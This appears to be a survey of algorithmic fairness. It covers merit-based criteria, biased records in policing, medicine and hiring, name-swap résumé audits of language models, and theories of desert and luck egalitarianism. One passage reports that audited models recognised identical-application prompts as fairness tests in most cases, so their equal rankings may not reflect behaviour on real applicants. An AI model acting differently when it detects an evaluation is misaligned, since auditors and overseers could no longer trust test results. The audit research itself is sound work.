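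The bank treats the loan as the benefit, compares men with women, and decides that only people who would repay a loan have a claim to one. Without a fairness requirement, it would lend only to applicants with strong files. It would then lend to 480 of the 640 men who would repay (75 per cent) but only 160 of the 480 women who would (33 per cent). The cheapest way to equalise these rates is to lend also to 500 of the 800 women with weak files, chosen by lottery. This adds 200 women who repay, which raises the women's rate to 75 per cent and reduces the bank's expected profit from £144,000 to £114,000.

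In step 6, the bank might decide that the women's rate need only be four fifths of the men's, or 60 per cent. It would then make 320 extra loans instead of 500, costing £19,200 instead of £30,000. American regulators use a similar four-fifths rule for hiring, but apply it to the share of all applicants who are selected.

Other choices of J would have led to other rules. The table shows the most profitable rule under each criterion.

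| Criterion | Loans to men | Loans to women | Would-be repayers who get loans (men, women) | Borrowers who repay (men, women) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 200 | 75%, 33% | 80%, 80% | £144,000 |
| Statistical parity | 600 | 600 | 75%, 67% | 80%, 53% | £120,000 |
| Equal rates among would-be repayers | 600 | 700 | 75%, 75% | 80%, 51% | £114,000 |
| Separation | 327 | 291 | 41%, 41% | 80%, 68% | £89,500 |

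The bank's original rule satisfies sufficiency, since in both groups 80 per cent of borrowers repay and 40 per cent of those refused would have repaid. It also satisfies conditional parity if the strength of the file is the listed feature. Someone who thinks merit is a person's present chance of repaying would therefore call the original rule fair. They would object to equalising approval rates among would-be repayers, because 62.5 per cent of women with weak files would then get loans and no men with equally weak files would. The disagreement is about whether J is the future repayment or the present chance of it.

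Full separation is much more expensive because men and women who would default must also be equally likely to get loans. The bank's best option is to lend to all the women with strong files, 91 women with weak files, and only 327 of the 600 men with strong files. Women who would repay do slightly better than under the original rule, but men who would repay do far worse.

The result also depends on step 1. Equalising loan rates among would-be repayers means lending to 300 more women who will default, and if default is very harmful, women might be worse off on average than before. *The more the merrier* (2025) reports a recommendation to use separation for credit scoring, partly because defaults hurt clients more than lenders, so that equal loan rates (statistical parity) would make discrimination worse. But in this example statistical parity leads to only 240 more defaults among women, so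 the harm of default counts even more strongly against equality among would-be repayers, which is one half of separation.

Baumann and Heitz apply their procedure to records of American defendants. They treat release as the benefit and not reoffending as merit, and the only fairness issue they consider is the detention of people who would not reoffend. If judges detained everyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.5, they would detain 35 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 21 per cent of the white ones. The most accurate rule that equalises these rates detains 30 per cent of both, using a threshold of 0.51 for black defendants and 0.44 for white defendants. Accuracy falls only from 66.8 to 66.2 per cent, but the rule would detain a white defendant with a predicted risk of 0.47 and release a black defendant with the same risk.

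### Deriving the criteria from equality of opportunity

Heidari and colleagues derived the criteria from two theories of equality of opportunity before Loi and colleagues proposed a single principle with a placeholder for merit. On the Rawlsian theory, people with the same talent and ambition should have the same prospects whatever their background. On the luck egalitarian theory, which they take from John Roemer, people should have the same prospects if their effort ranks equally within their own groups. Suppose that effort is measured in years of education. In one group, Alice has five years and Anna three, and in the other, Ben has seven and Bob five. The Rawlsian theory requires equal prospects for Alice and Bob, who have the same education, while Roemer's requires them for Alice and Ben, who each have the most education in their group.

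Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as what they actually get minus what they should get, given the features for which they are accountable. Advantage may be negative. A fair algorithm gives equally deserving people the same prospects of advantage, whatever their group.

| Criterion | What people should get | What they actually get | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | True label | Prediction | Rawlsian |
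| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | Prediction | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | Squared error of the prediction | Rawlsian |
| Sufficiency | Prediction | True label | Luck egalitarian |

Baumann and Heitz point out that subtracting what people should get makes no difference when we compare only people who should get the same. The Rawlsian version therefore agrees with fair equality of chances for yes-or-no decisions. However, the merit variable in the Rawlsian version covers only accountability, while J in fair equality of chances can also be need.

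Heidari and colleagues object to equal accuracy because it does not distinguish errors that help people from errors that harm them. The original grader, for example, is equally accurate for Buddhists and Muslims because it makes 101 mistakes about each group, but 100 of the mistakes about Buddhists lower a grade and 100 of the mistakes about Muslims raise one.

The derivation of sufficiency is less convincing. Since there are only two possible predictions, Heidari and colleagues treat them as two ranks and compare people with the same prediction. This removes the adjustment for group that made Roemer's theory distinctive. Among the grader's students, the middle-ranked Buddhist has a B and the middle-ranked Muslim has an A. Roemer would compare these two students, but sufficiency compares students with the same grade.

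They could not derive sufficiency from the Rawlsian theory, because that theory requires merit to be independent of the policy being assessed, and a prediction depends on the algorithm. Loi and colleagues derive both criteria from one principle by allowing J to be the decision. This is simpler, but it drops a restriction that would have ruled out the racing example.

### Equal errors or equal benefits

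Kuppler and colleagues reject this way of justifying separation and sufficiency. They argue that a true label can entitle someone to more resources but not to fewer errors, and that everyone should face the same probability of error, whatever their sex, education or true label. Suppose a grader is right about 90 per cent of A papers and 60 per cent of B papers for students of both religions. The grader satisfies separation, but Kuppler and colleagues would object that students who wrote B papers are four times as likely to be graded wrongly as students who wrote A papers.

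This is a good objection if separation is meant to distribute accuracy. But the students who wrote B papers are getting undeserved As, so few of them would complain about the higher risk. Loi and colleagues count the grade, not its correctness, as the benefit, so they do not have to treat an undeserved A as a loss to the student who gets it.

Kuppler and colleagues also argue that a prediction should describe the world as it is, and that a separate rule should determine who gets what. Scantamburlo and colleagues similarly hold that only decisions can be fair or unfair, because predictions affect people only when somebody uses them. The bank's options support this view, since all four rules use the same predictions and differ only in what the bank does with them. The view is also compatible with deriving criteria from J and U, if one applies those criteria to the decisions.

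More recent work, such as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, follows the same approach. *Shapley meets Rawls* recommends separation to reward merit and effort, because it compares people who are truly qualified. That recommendation depends on the accuracy of the true label. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* treats the deserved decision as hidden. If the recorded decision differs from it, an auditor who uses the records as J can find separation perfectly satisfied while comparing the wrong people.

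## Estimating merit from biased records

Court records usually show whether the police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another crime. Cangiotti and Loi call the fact that justifies an outcome the "moral ground truth". In machine learning, "ground truth" typically means something observed, such as an arrest. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites Jacobs and Wallach's argument that many failures of fairness come from mismatches between a concept such as merit and its proxy in the data.

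### Arrests instead of crimes

The mismatch is especially troublesome when it is larger for one group than another. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police are more than twice as likely to arrest black Americans for drug offences. They thought, on limited evidence, that policing made little difference to arrests for violent crime. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race.

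Suppose a court tries out a tool that rates defendants as high or low risk. It releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, whatever their rating, and waits to see whom the police arrest again. The police catch everyone in group A who reoffends, but miss 100 of the 500 people in group B who do.

| Rated high risk among those who | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have a new arrest on record | 300 of 400 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
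| Have no new arrest on record | 150 of 600 (25%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Really reoffended | 300 of 400 (75%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |
| Really did not reoffend | 150 of 600 (25%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |

On the recorded labels, the tool satisfies separation, since its ratings do not depend on group among people with the same arrest record. It also satisfies sufficiency, because two thirds of the people it rates as high risk in each group have a new arrest. But if people deserve a low rating when they do not reoffend, a deserving member of group A has a 25 per cent chance of a high rating, compared with 15 per cent in group B. This does not show in the records because they list 100 offenders in group B as people who stayed out of trouble, and the tool correctly rated 75 of those offenders as high risk.

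An auditor might know roughly how many offenders the police missed but not who they were. If the tool rated all 100 missed offenders in group B as high risk, it wrongly gave that rating to only 50 of the 500 people in the group who did not reoffend, or 10 per cent. If it rated all 100 as low risk, it wrongly rated 150 of the 500 as high risk, or 30 per cent. The figure for group A, 25 per cent, lies between the two, so the auditor could not tell which group the tool treated worse. Fogliato and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for several measures of fairness.

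Fogliato and colleagues used their bounds to re-examine COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. A common reply was that the gap reflected different rates of rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by assuming that the two groups reoffended at the same rate, which meant that 12 per cent of the white defendants had reoffended without appearing in the records. For most ways of dividing these hidden offenders between high and low ratings, the gaps between the groups grew, so equal rates of reoffending would not by themselves have made the tool's errors equal.

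In medicine, researchers could check the record against something closer to merit. American hospitals use a scoring tool to decide which patients should get extra help with complex illnesses. If need justifies the help, J is how ill the patient is, but the tool predicted how much the patient's care would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care reduced spending on them. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

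Collecting more information does not necessarily correct for biased records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods have little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because fewer crimes lead to the same number of arrests there. Yet a program trained to predict arrests will give that person the higher score, since they are in fact more likely to be arrested. In a simulated population, adding the neighbourhood as an input always improved predictions of arrest, but it made predictions of crime worse when neighbourhood and behaviour were only weakly related.

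*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that even fairly weak bias in the labels of a disadvantaged group may make it better to leave that group out of the training data.

### The deserved decision as a hidden variable

In hiring, the recorded decisions are often the ones suspected of being unjust. An employer's files show which applicants it called for interview, so a program trained to imitate those decisions will reproduce past discrimination along with the employer's legitimate standards. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao try to separate the two by treating the recorded decision as an imperfect measurement of the decision the applicant deserved. They define discrimination as denying a callback to someone who deserved one, and preferential treatment as giving a callback to someone who did not.

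Since nobody can observe the deserved decision, the method relies on three assumptions:

1. Among applicants with the same relevant characteristics, the deserved decision does not depend on group.
2. Bias works in only one direction. Employers never give undeserved callbacks to members of the disadvantaged group, and never deny deserved callbacks to members of the advantaged group.
3. Some additional feature helps to predict the deserved decision but does not affect how often bias changes the decision.

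Résumé quality might be such a feature. If employers reject 40 per cent of deserving black applicants out of prejudice, the third assumption requires that they reject 40 per cent of those with strong résumés and 40 per cent of those with weak ones.

Let t₀ be the share of applicants with weak résumés who deserve a callback, and t₁ the share of those with strong résumés. Let d be the rate of discrimination, the share of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group whom employers reject. Let p be the rate of preference, the share of undeserving applicants in the advantaged group whom employers call. The assumptions then give four equations, shown here with an invented set of callback rates:

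| Group | Résumé | Callback rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | Weak | t₀(1 − d) | 0.12 |
| Disadvantaged | Strong | t₁(1 − d) | 0.30 |
| Advantaged | Weak | t₀ + (1 − t₀)p | 0.28 |
| Advantaged | Strong | t₁ + (1 − t₁)p | 0.55 |

There are four equations and four unknowns, and we can solve them in steps:

1. Discrimination reduces both of the disadvantaged group's callback rates in the same proportion, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. Therefore t₁/t₀ = 0.30/0.12 = 2.5.
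2. Preference does the same to the advantaged group's rejection rates, which are 0.72 and 0.45. Therefore (1 − t₁)/(1 − t₀) = 0.45/0.72 = 0.625.
3. Substituting 2.5t₀ for t₁ gives 1 − 2.5t₀ = 0.625(1 − t₀), so t₀ = 0.2 and t₁ = 0.5.
4. Discrimination is d = 1 − 0.12/0.2 = 0.4, and preference is p = 1 − 0.72/0.8 = 0.1.

Twenty per cent of applicants with weak résumés and 50 per cent of those with strong ones deserved a callback. Employers rejected 40 per cent of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and called back 10 per cent of undeserving applicants in the advantaged group.

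If the four rows contain equal numbers of people, an average of 35 per cent deserve a callback. The share of undeserved decisions is then 0.35 × 0.4 = 14 per cent in the disadvantaged group, 0.65 × 0.1 = 6.5 per cent in the advantaged group, and 10.25 per cent overall.

### Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés

Zhang, Ying and Miao applied their method to a well-known experiment from *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer four fictitious résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among white people and the other a name common among black people. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and used a survey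 to check that people associated them with the intended race.

Researchers sent employers 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and 2,435 with black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the first group and 6.45 per cent of the second. A white-sounding name raised the chance of a callback about as much as eight extra years of experience. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap, although an employer might associate a name with more than race. The experiment measured only callbacks, not job offers or wages.

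From these 4,870 résumés, Zhang, Ying and Miao estimate that 1.61 per cent of decisions, or about 78, were undeserved, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 2.36 per cent. The percentage seems small partly because employers made only about 390 callbacks.

The estimate is also almost exactly half the 3.20-point gap between the two callback rates. Under the assumptions, the share of undeserved decisions at any level of quality is td in the disadvantaged group and (1 − t)p in the advantaged group, and the gap between the groups is the sum of these shares. When half the résumés have each kind of name, the overall share is their average, which is half the gap. In the invented case, too, the average callback rates differ by 20.5 points and 10.25 per cent of decisions are undeserved. In an experiment like this one, halving the difference between the callback rates would therefore have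 given nearly the same total.

The method adds a way to divide the total between discrimination and preference. If every applicant's deserved rate were 9.65 per cent, employers would have denied deserved callbacks to about 78 black applicants and favoured nobody. If it were 6.45 per cent, they would have given undeserved callbacks to about 78 white applicants and discriminated against nobody. The overall rates fit both accounts equally well, so the choice between them depends on the third assumption, about résumé quality.

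Zhang, Ying and Miao conclude that discrimination was the main problem, and estimate almost no preference for white applicants. They estimate little discrimination against most applicants, but a rate of around 60 per cent for a cluster of 100 to 200 people, nearly all of them applying to be sales representatives. They suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination. However, Bertrand and Mullainathan could not statistically distinguish the racial gaps in different occupations. Among female names, the gap was 1.5 percentage points in sales jobs and 3.9 in administrative jobs, which gives little support to the idea that discrimination was unusually high in sales.

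The data on quality raise a further doubt:

| | Lower-quality résumés | Higher-quality résumés | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | 8.50% | 10.79% | 27% |
| Black-sounding names | 6.19% | 6.70% | 8% |

Under the four equations, a better résumé should raise the disadvantaged group's callback rate by at least as large a proportion as the advantaged group's, but the disadvantaged group's rate rose by a smaller proportion. Solving the equations with these rates gives deserved rates of 23 and 25 per cent, far above the actual callback rates for either group, and an impossible preference rate of about minus 19 per cent.

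This does not refute the method, because the increase for black names was small enough to be due to chance, and Zhang, Ying and Miao apply the equations to applicants with similar experience, education and other characteristics, not to the pooled rates. But the pattern gives some reason to suspect that employers paid less attention to good qualifications when the applicant had a black name. If so, bias depended on the applicant's quality and the third assumption is false.

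Zhang, Ying and Miao defend the assumption by pointing out that the researchers never told employers which résumés they had classed as higher quality. But quality can help to predict callbacks only through details employers could see. For example, 92 per cent of the higher-quality résumés had an email address, compared with 3 per cent of the others, and the method does not hold email addresses fixed. An employer's prejudice could depend on such details even if the employer knew nothing of the classification.

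### When the assumptions fail

Zhang, Ying and Miao tested the method on artificial applicants whose deserved decisions were known. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times at sample sizes of 2,000 and 4,000. They then violated the second assumption by giving some undeserved favourable decisions to the disadvantaged group and some undeserved rejections to the advantaged group.

| Rate of bias in the "wrong" direction | Intervals containing the true share of undeserved decisions (2,000 applicants) | The same (4,000 applicants) |
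|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| 10% | 85.1% | 83.6% |

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. When the records are biased, a larger sample makes the interval narrower without moving it closer to the true value, so the interval contains that value less often.

The method was more robust at ranking people. Given one deserving and one undeserving applicant chosen at random, it scored the deserving one higher 82 per cent of the time with 4,000 applicants, and 80 per cent of the time even when bias in the wrong direction reached 10 per cent. A conventional program trained to predict the recorded decisions did so only about 60 per cent of the time. The conventional program was much better at predicting those decisions, but they included the bias.

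The simulations changed the assumptions by known amounts, but an auditor would have to guess those amounts. Suppose that, in the invented case, employers also called 5 per cent of the undeserving applicants in the disadvantaged group. The same four callback rates would then imply deserved rates of about 13 and 45 per cent instead of 20 and 50, and a preference rate of 17.5 per cent instead of 10. Because the callback rates fit both sets of numbers perfectly, Zhang, Ying and Miao recommend repeating the analysis with different values for such errors and provide formulas for doing so. They report that their results for the résumés changed little under mild or moderate violations but could change substantially under severe ones.

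### Deserved or merely unbiased

Zhang, Ying and Miao describe the deserved decision both as the one that fits a person's actions, efforts or abilities and as the one that would have been made without unfairness. The two descriptions match the same decision only if the decision-maker's standards are right.

The equations support only the second description. Discrimination can only lower the disadvantaged group's callback rate, and preference can only raise the advantaged group's, so the deserved rate must lie between the two observed rates. The method can therefore never show that an employer was too harsh or too generous to everyone. If an employer rejects all applicants with an employment gap, including those who were caring for a dying parent, but treats black and white applicants alike, the method would count those rejections as deserved.

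The calculation would also work with a ridiculous standard of merit. Suppose an employer prefers people born in summer, and we replace "strong" and "weak" résumés in the invented case with summer and winter birthdays. If the callback rates are the same, the equations again give deserved rates of 50 and 20 per cent. The calculation does not show that résumé quality is relevant to a job and that birthdays are not. Zhang, Ying and Miao acknowledge that a coin toss would satisfy their first assumption without giving people what they deserve. Their third assumption excludes the coin toss, because no feature of an applicant predicts how the coin will land, but it does not exclude birthdays.

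Another difficulty is that the applicants are fictitious, so they have no abilities and have never made any effort. A deserved rate of 20 per cent means that if we sent the same résumé to five employers, on average one callback would be deserved. This could make sense if the jobs differ, because the same person may deserve an interview for one but not another. But the method infers what applicants deserve from how employers behave, after removing the estimated effect of race, and does not compare the résumé with the requirements of each job.

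It would be clearer to say that the method estimates what employers would have decided by their own standards if they had not been biased between the groups. This is still worth knowing because it may show that an employer applied its own standards unequally. In one extension, a decision-maker can also specify in advance how much extra support a disadvantaged group should receive, but that amount cannot be estimated from the data.

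### Résumé audits of language models

An experiment that changes only the name on a résumé avoids some of these problems. If a name is not part of merit, two applicants with otherwise identical résumés are equal in J, whether J is experience, skill or anything else on the page. When only one gets a callback, the inequality is undeserved, even if we cannot say which decision was right. Researchers now use this design to test language models, which some employers use to screen applications.

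*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 in the role of a hiring manager. Each model considered 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job postings and answered yes or no to each applicant separately. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black name. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured black names, by as much as 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

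The racial gap measures only part of the undeserved inequality. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the black name in 443. Its gap of 2.12 points reflects only the difference between those two numbers. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. Every model released since 2024, including those with no significant racial gap, did so in at least 547 pairs.

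Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They also varied only the names, but asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In rankings, however, the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race or gender they found. Like a name, a place in a list is not a form of merit, so this inequality is also undeserved, although it need not disadvantage any socially salient group.

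Their results also cast doubt on the simplest audits. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. But when asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases, so these ties are weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants. The models gave that description only 2 per cent of the time when the applications differed in quality and the comparison was harder to spot, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their conclusions about ranking on those comparisons. For hiring, a follow-up test ruled out a penalty as large as one that an earlier study had reported for charitable aid, but the tests for lending and triage were too imprecise to do so.

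Holding merit fixed is harder when an audit changes more than the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a suitable salary for each version. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions than for the female versions, depending on the model and whether it was assigned the role of an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

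Work history, education and skills were the same in every version, but some descriptions differed. In one example, the man was a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager". These words could describe different qualifications, so the two applicants may not be equal in merit. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four of the models on 300 résumés that used the same descriptions for the man and the woman. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

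Even a perfectly matched pair of applicants tests only one way in which race or gender can affect a decision. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, warn that experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects of identity are as easy to change as a name. Experimenters also have to give both applicants the same work history, whereas outside the experiment, an applicant whom earlier employers turned away because of race may have less experience to list.

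## When merit itself was unequally acquired

An applicant whom earlier employers rejected because of her race may now be worse at the job than her rivals. Her résumé would then be accurate, so correcting it for bias would not help her. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society with a similar problem, where warriors hold the most desirable positions and any child may compete for them. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) explains that warriors' children still win, because other families cannot give their children the same resources and training.

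Suppose the competition measures fighting ability perfectly. If J is fighting ability, equally able children have the same chance of winning whoever their parents are, so the competition satisfies fair equality of chances. The losers can still complain that they had little chance to develop that ability.

### Rawls on undeserved talents

Rawls wrote that "We do not deserve our place in the distribution of native endowments", and that we do not deserve our starting place in society either. Philosophers have often read this as part of an argument against rewarding merit:

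1. Nobody deserves the talents or the family they are born with.
2. What people achieve depends largely on their talents and family.
3. People deserve a reward for an achievement only if they deserve whatever made the achievement possible.
4. People therefore do not deserve larger rewards for larger achievements.

Few people dispute premise 1, since nobody does anything before birth that could earn them a talent. Premise 2 would be weaker if effort were independent of luck, but Rawls thought that even the character people need to make an effort depends largely on a fortunate upbringing. Most critics attack premise 3, which Rawls does not state outright. Nozick replied that people need not deserve the foundations of their desert "all the way down". For example, the diners in Feldman's restaurant case deserve compensation because the food poisoned them, although they did not deserve to be poisoned.

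Premise 3 is also too strong, because it implies that nobody could ever deserve anything, including punishment. To deserve a medal for her speed, a runner would have to deserve the discipline that made her fast, then the upbringing that made her disciplined, and so on back to something that happened before she was born. A critic of the warrior society who accepted the premise could no longer say that the losing children deserved better, though she could still appeal to equality or need.

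This reply supports the winners' claim to their positions, but it does not justify a society that trains only some of its children. A warrior's daughter may deserve her position because she fights well, but children whom nobody taught to fight have a just complaint. Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity addresses their complaint, because it requires equal prospects for people with the same talent and ambition. According to Arif Khan and colleagues, Rawls thought injustice could lie in how institutions respond to the distribution of talents and starting places, but not in the distribution itself. Under his difference principle, greater talent may bring greater rewards only if the inequality is to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

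### Luck egalitarianism

Luck egalitarians ask why talent should improve people's prospects when parentage should not, since nobody chooses either. They object to inequalities caused by unchosen luck, which they call brute luck, but accept those caused by option luck, such as losing a bet. If all the children in the warrior society had the same talent and training but some practised more, a luck egalitarian could accept the resulting inequality.

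*Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013) traces this view to Ronald Dworkin's 1981 work, which Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen followed in 1989. Dworkin wanted to equalise people's resources, including their talents and health, but nobody can transfer a talent. He therefore asked what insurance people would buy against bad luck at birth if they all had the same amount to spend and did not know what they would be born with. A just society would make the payments those policies specify.

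Roemer and Trannoy warn that this can have perverse results. In their example, a disability gives Bob half as much welfare as Andrea from the same wealth. Suppose each has £50,000, and welfare is the square root of wealth for Andrea and half that for Bob. Someone with an even chance of being born as either would maximise their expected welfare by arranging for Andrea to have £80,000 and Bob £20,000, because Andrea gets more welfare from the same wealth. The insurance would therefore transfer £30,000 from Bob, who is disabled, to Andrea.

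### Desert and responsibility

Luck egalitarians usually speak of responsibility instead of desert. Knight (2011) argues in *Responsibility, desert, and justice* that desert fits our intuitions about justice better. He thinks people's acts can make them deserving only if they are responsible for those acts. But we can call an act responsible on prudential or moral grounds, whereas desert is always moral. Someone who turns down an easy, well-paid teaching job to do more good in a poor country may be financially irresponsible, but that does not make them undeserving.

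Desert and responsibility also have different implications for things that merely happen to people. Nobody is responsible for the injuries of someone hit by a meteorite, so a theory based only on responsibility would give no reason to compensate the victim. Knight points out that luck egalitarians would compensate the victim for the sake of equality. On his account of desert, the victim should be compensated because they have become worse off without becoming less deserving.

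Knight's last comparison concerns an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn and then needs medical care. Knight thinks that people may deserve to have their basic needs met simply because they are people, so desert can give a reason to treat the driver even though responsibility gives none. Someone who separates need from desert, as Miller does, could reply that this is really a principle of need.

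On either view, going to a good school is luck, so pupils can take no credit for the extra marks it brings them. The views differ on a pupil who ignored good teaching and left school unable to read. Responsibility alone would give no reason to offer him lessons as an adult, but desert, as Knight understands it, could give one.

### Roemer's ranks

To apply luck egalitarianism, one has to separate effort from circumstances. This is difficult because circumstances also affect how much effort people make. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, proposes comparing people only with others who faced the same circumstances:

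1. List the circumstances for which society does not hold people responsible, such as their parents' income.
2. Put people with the same circumstances into one group, which Roemer calls a type.
3. Rank the members of each type by effort or, if nobody can observe effort, by outcome.
4. Count people with the same rank in different types as having tried equally hard.

In Heidari and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob both had five years of education, but Alice counts as having tried harder because she ranked first in her group and he ranked last in his. Roemer judges effort by rank within a group because the spread of effort in the group is a fact about the group, for which no individual is responsible.

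Ideally, a policy would give people of equal rank equal outcomes. Since that is rarely possible at every rank at once, Roemer takes the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank, averages these over all the ranks, and chooses the policy with the highest average. If v(t, p) is the outcome for type t at rank p, the policy should maximise

∫ minₜ v(t, p) dp, where p runs from 0 to 1.

The table shows yearly wages, in thousands of pounds, under three invented policies for funding schools. The types are equally large, and in each type half the people make a low effort and half make a high effort.

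| Policy | Poor, low effort | Poor, high effort | Rich, low effort | Rich, high effort | Average wage | Lowest wage | Roemer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 22.5 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 14 | 26 | 16 | 30 | 21.5 | 14 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 20 | 15 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 17.5 |

A utilitarian who wanted to maximise total wages would choose A, and someone who cared only about the worst-off individual would choose C. Roemer's rule selects B because it gives priority to the worse-off type at each level of effort, but no special priority to people who make less effort.

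### An admissions gap under three kinds of merit

Arif Khan and colleagues apply Roemer's ranks to university admissions, comparing applicants at the 80th percentile of two groups. Suppose 100 pupils from a poor school and 100 from a rich school apply to a university. Scores are spread evenly from 20 to 70 at the poor school and from 35 to 85 at the rich one, so the 80th percentile is 60 at the poor school and 75 at the rich one.

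The university admits everyone with at least 65 points, which means 10 applicants from the poor school and 40 from the rich school. It rejects Maya, who is at the 80th percentile of the poor school, and admits Tom, who is at the 80th percentile of the rich one.

The gap in admission rates is 30 percentage points. To see how much of it is undeserved, we can ask how many poor-school applicants would get in if the university treated them like rich-school applicants with the same J.

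| J | Poor-school applicants who would get in | Deserved part of the gap | Undeserved part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 30 points | 0 points |
| Score, with 10 points added for the poor school | 30 | 10 points | 20 points |
| Rank within the school | 40 | 0 points | 30 points |

If J is the score, Tom has more merit than Maya. If J is rank, they are equally deserving, and so are the other pairs between the 60th and 90th percentiles in which only the rich-school applicant gets in. The middle row represents the view that schooling explains 10 points of the 15-point gap between pupils of equal rank and the pupils are responsible for the other five.

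The university could instead admit the top 25 applicants from each school, which would require 57.5 points at the poor school and 72.5 at the rich one. This would remove the undeserved inequality if J is rank, but create a new one if J is the score. Among applicants with between 57.5 and 70 points, the university would admit all 25 from the poor school and reject all 25 from the rich school.

Admission may not be enough for Maya, who would probably have to work harder than Tom to do well at university. Arif Khan and colleagues think a luck egalitarian would only correct for past disadvantage, while a Rawlsian would also offer her tutoring or a scholarship. The Rawlsian view here is their own adaptation, since Rawls wrote about a society's institutions as a whole rather than single decisions.

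### What the ranks leave out

Roemer assumes that a person's rank measures their effort, that more effort leads to a better outcome, and that effort explains everything that type and policy do not. Luck therefore counts as effort, as he admits, and so does talent unless it is among the listed circumstances. Roemer calls this approach conservative because it attributes too much to effort, so disadvantaged people get too little compensation.

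If pupils at the rich school were responsible for some of their higher scores, comparing ranks would err in the other direction by cancelling that part of their merit. Jenkins objects that comparing effort between people in radically unequal circumstances is harder than Roemer supposes, and that grouping people into types does not fully control for their circumstances.

A person's rank also depends on how we define the types. Maya might be at the 80th percentile of her school but at the 95th among pupils there whose parents do not speak English. Defining types by more circumstances makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer people in each type. If each type contained only one person, there would be no ranks to compare.

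A university sees only the pupils who apply. If only the ten best of a poor school's 100 pupils apply, the weakest of them ranks last among the school's applicants despite outperforming 90 per cent of the school. The university should therefore use each applicant's rank within the whole school.

### When unequal lives support equal selection rates

When J is rank within a type, fair equality of chances between types requires statistical parity, meaning equal selection rates. Every type has the same share of its members at each rank, so if people of equal rank have equal chances, the types must have equal average chances. But equal selection rates don't guarantee equal chances at each rank. A university could choose the best 25 pupils from one school and 25 at random from the other, and the selection rates would still be equal.

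Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine a more general argument for equal rates. They distinguish between the potential people are born with, the abilities they later develop, and the measurements decision-makers use. They call the influences that turn equal potential into unequal abilities "life's bias". For example, members of a poorer group may have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships, and may really be less qualified as a result.

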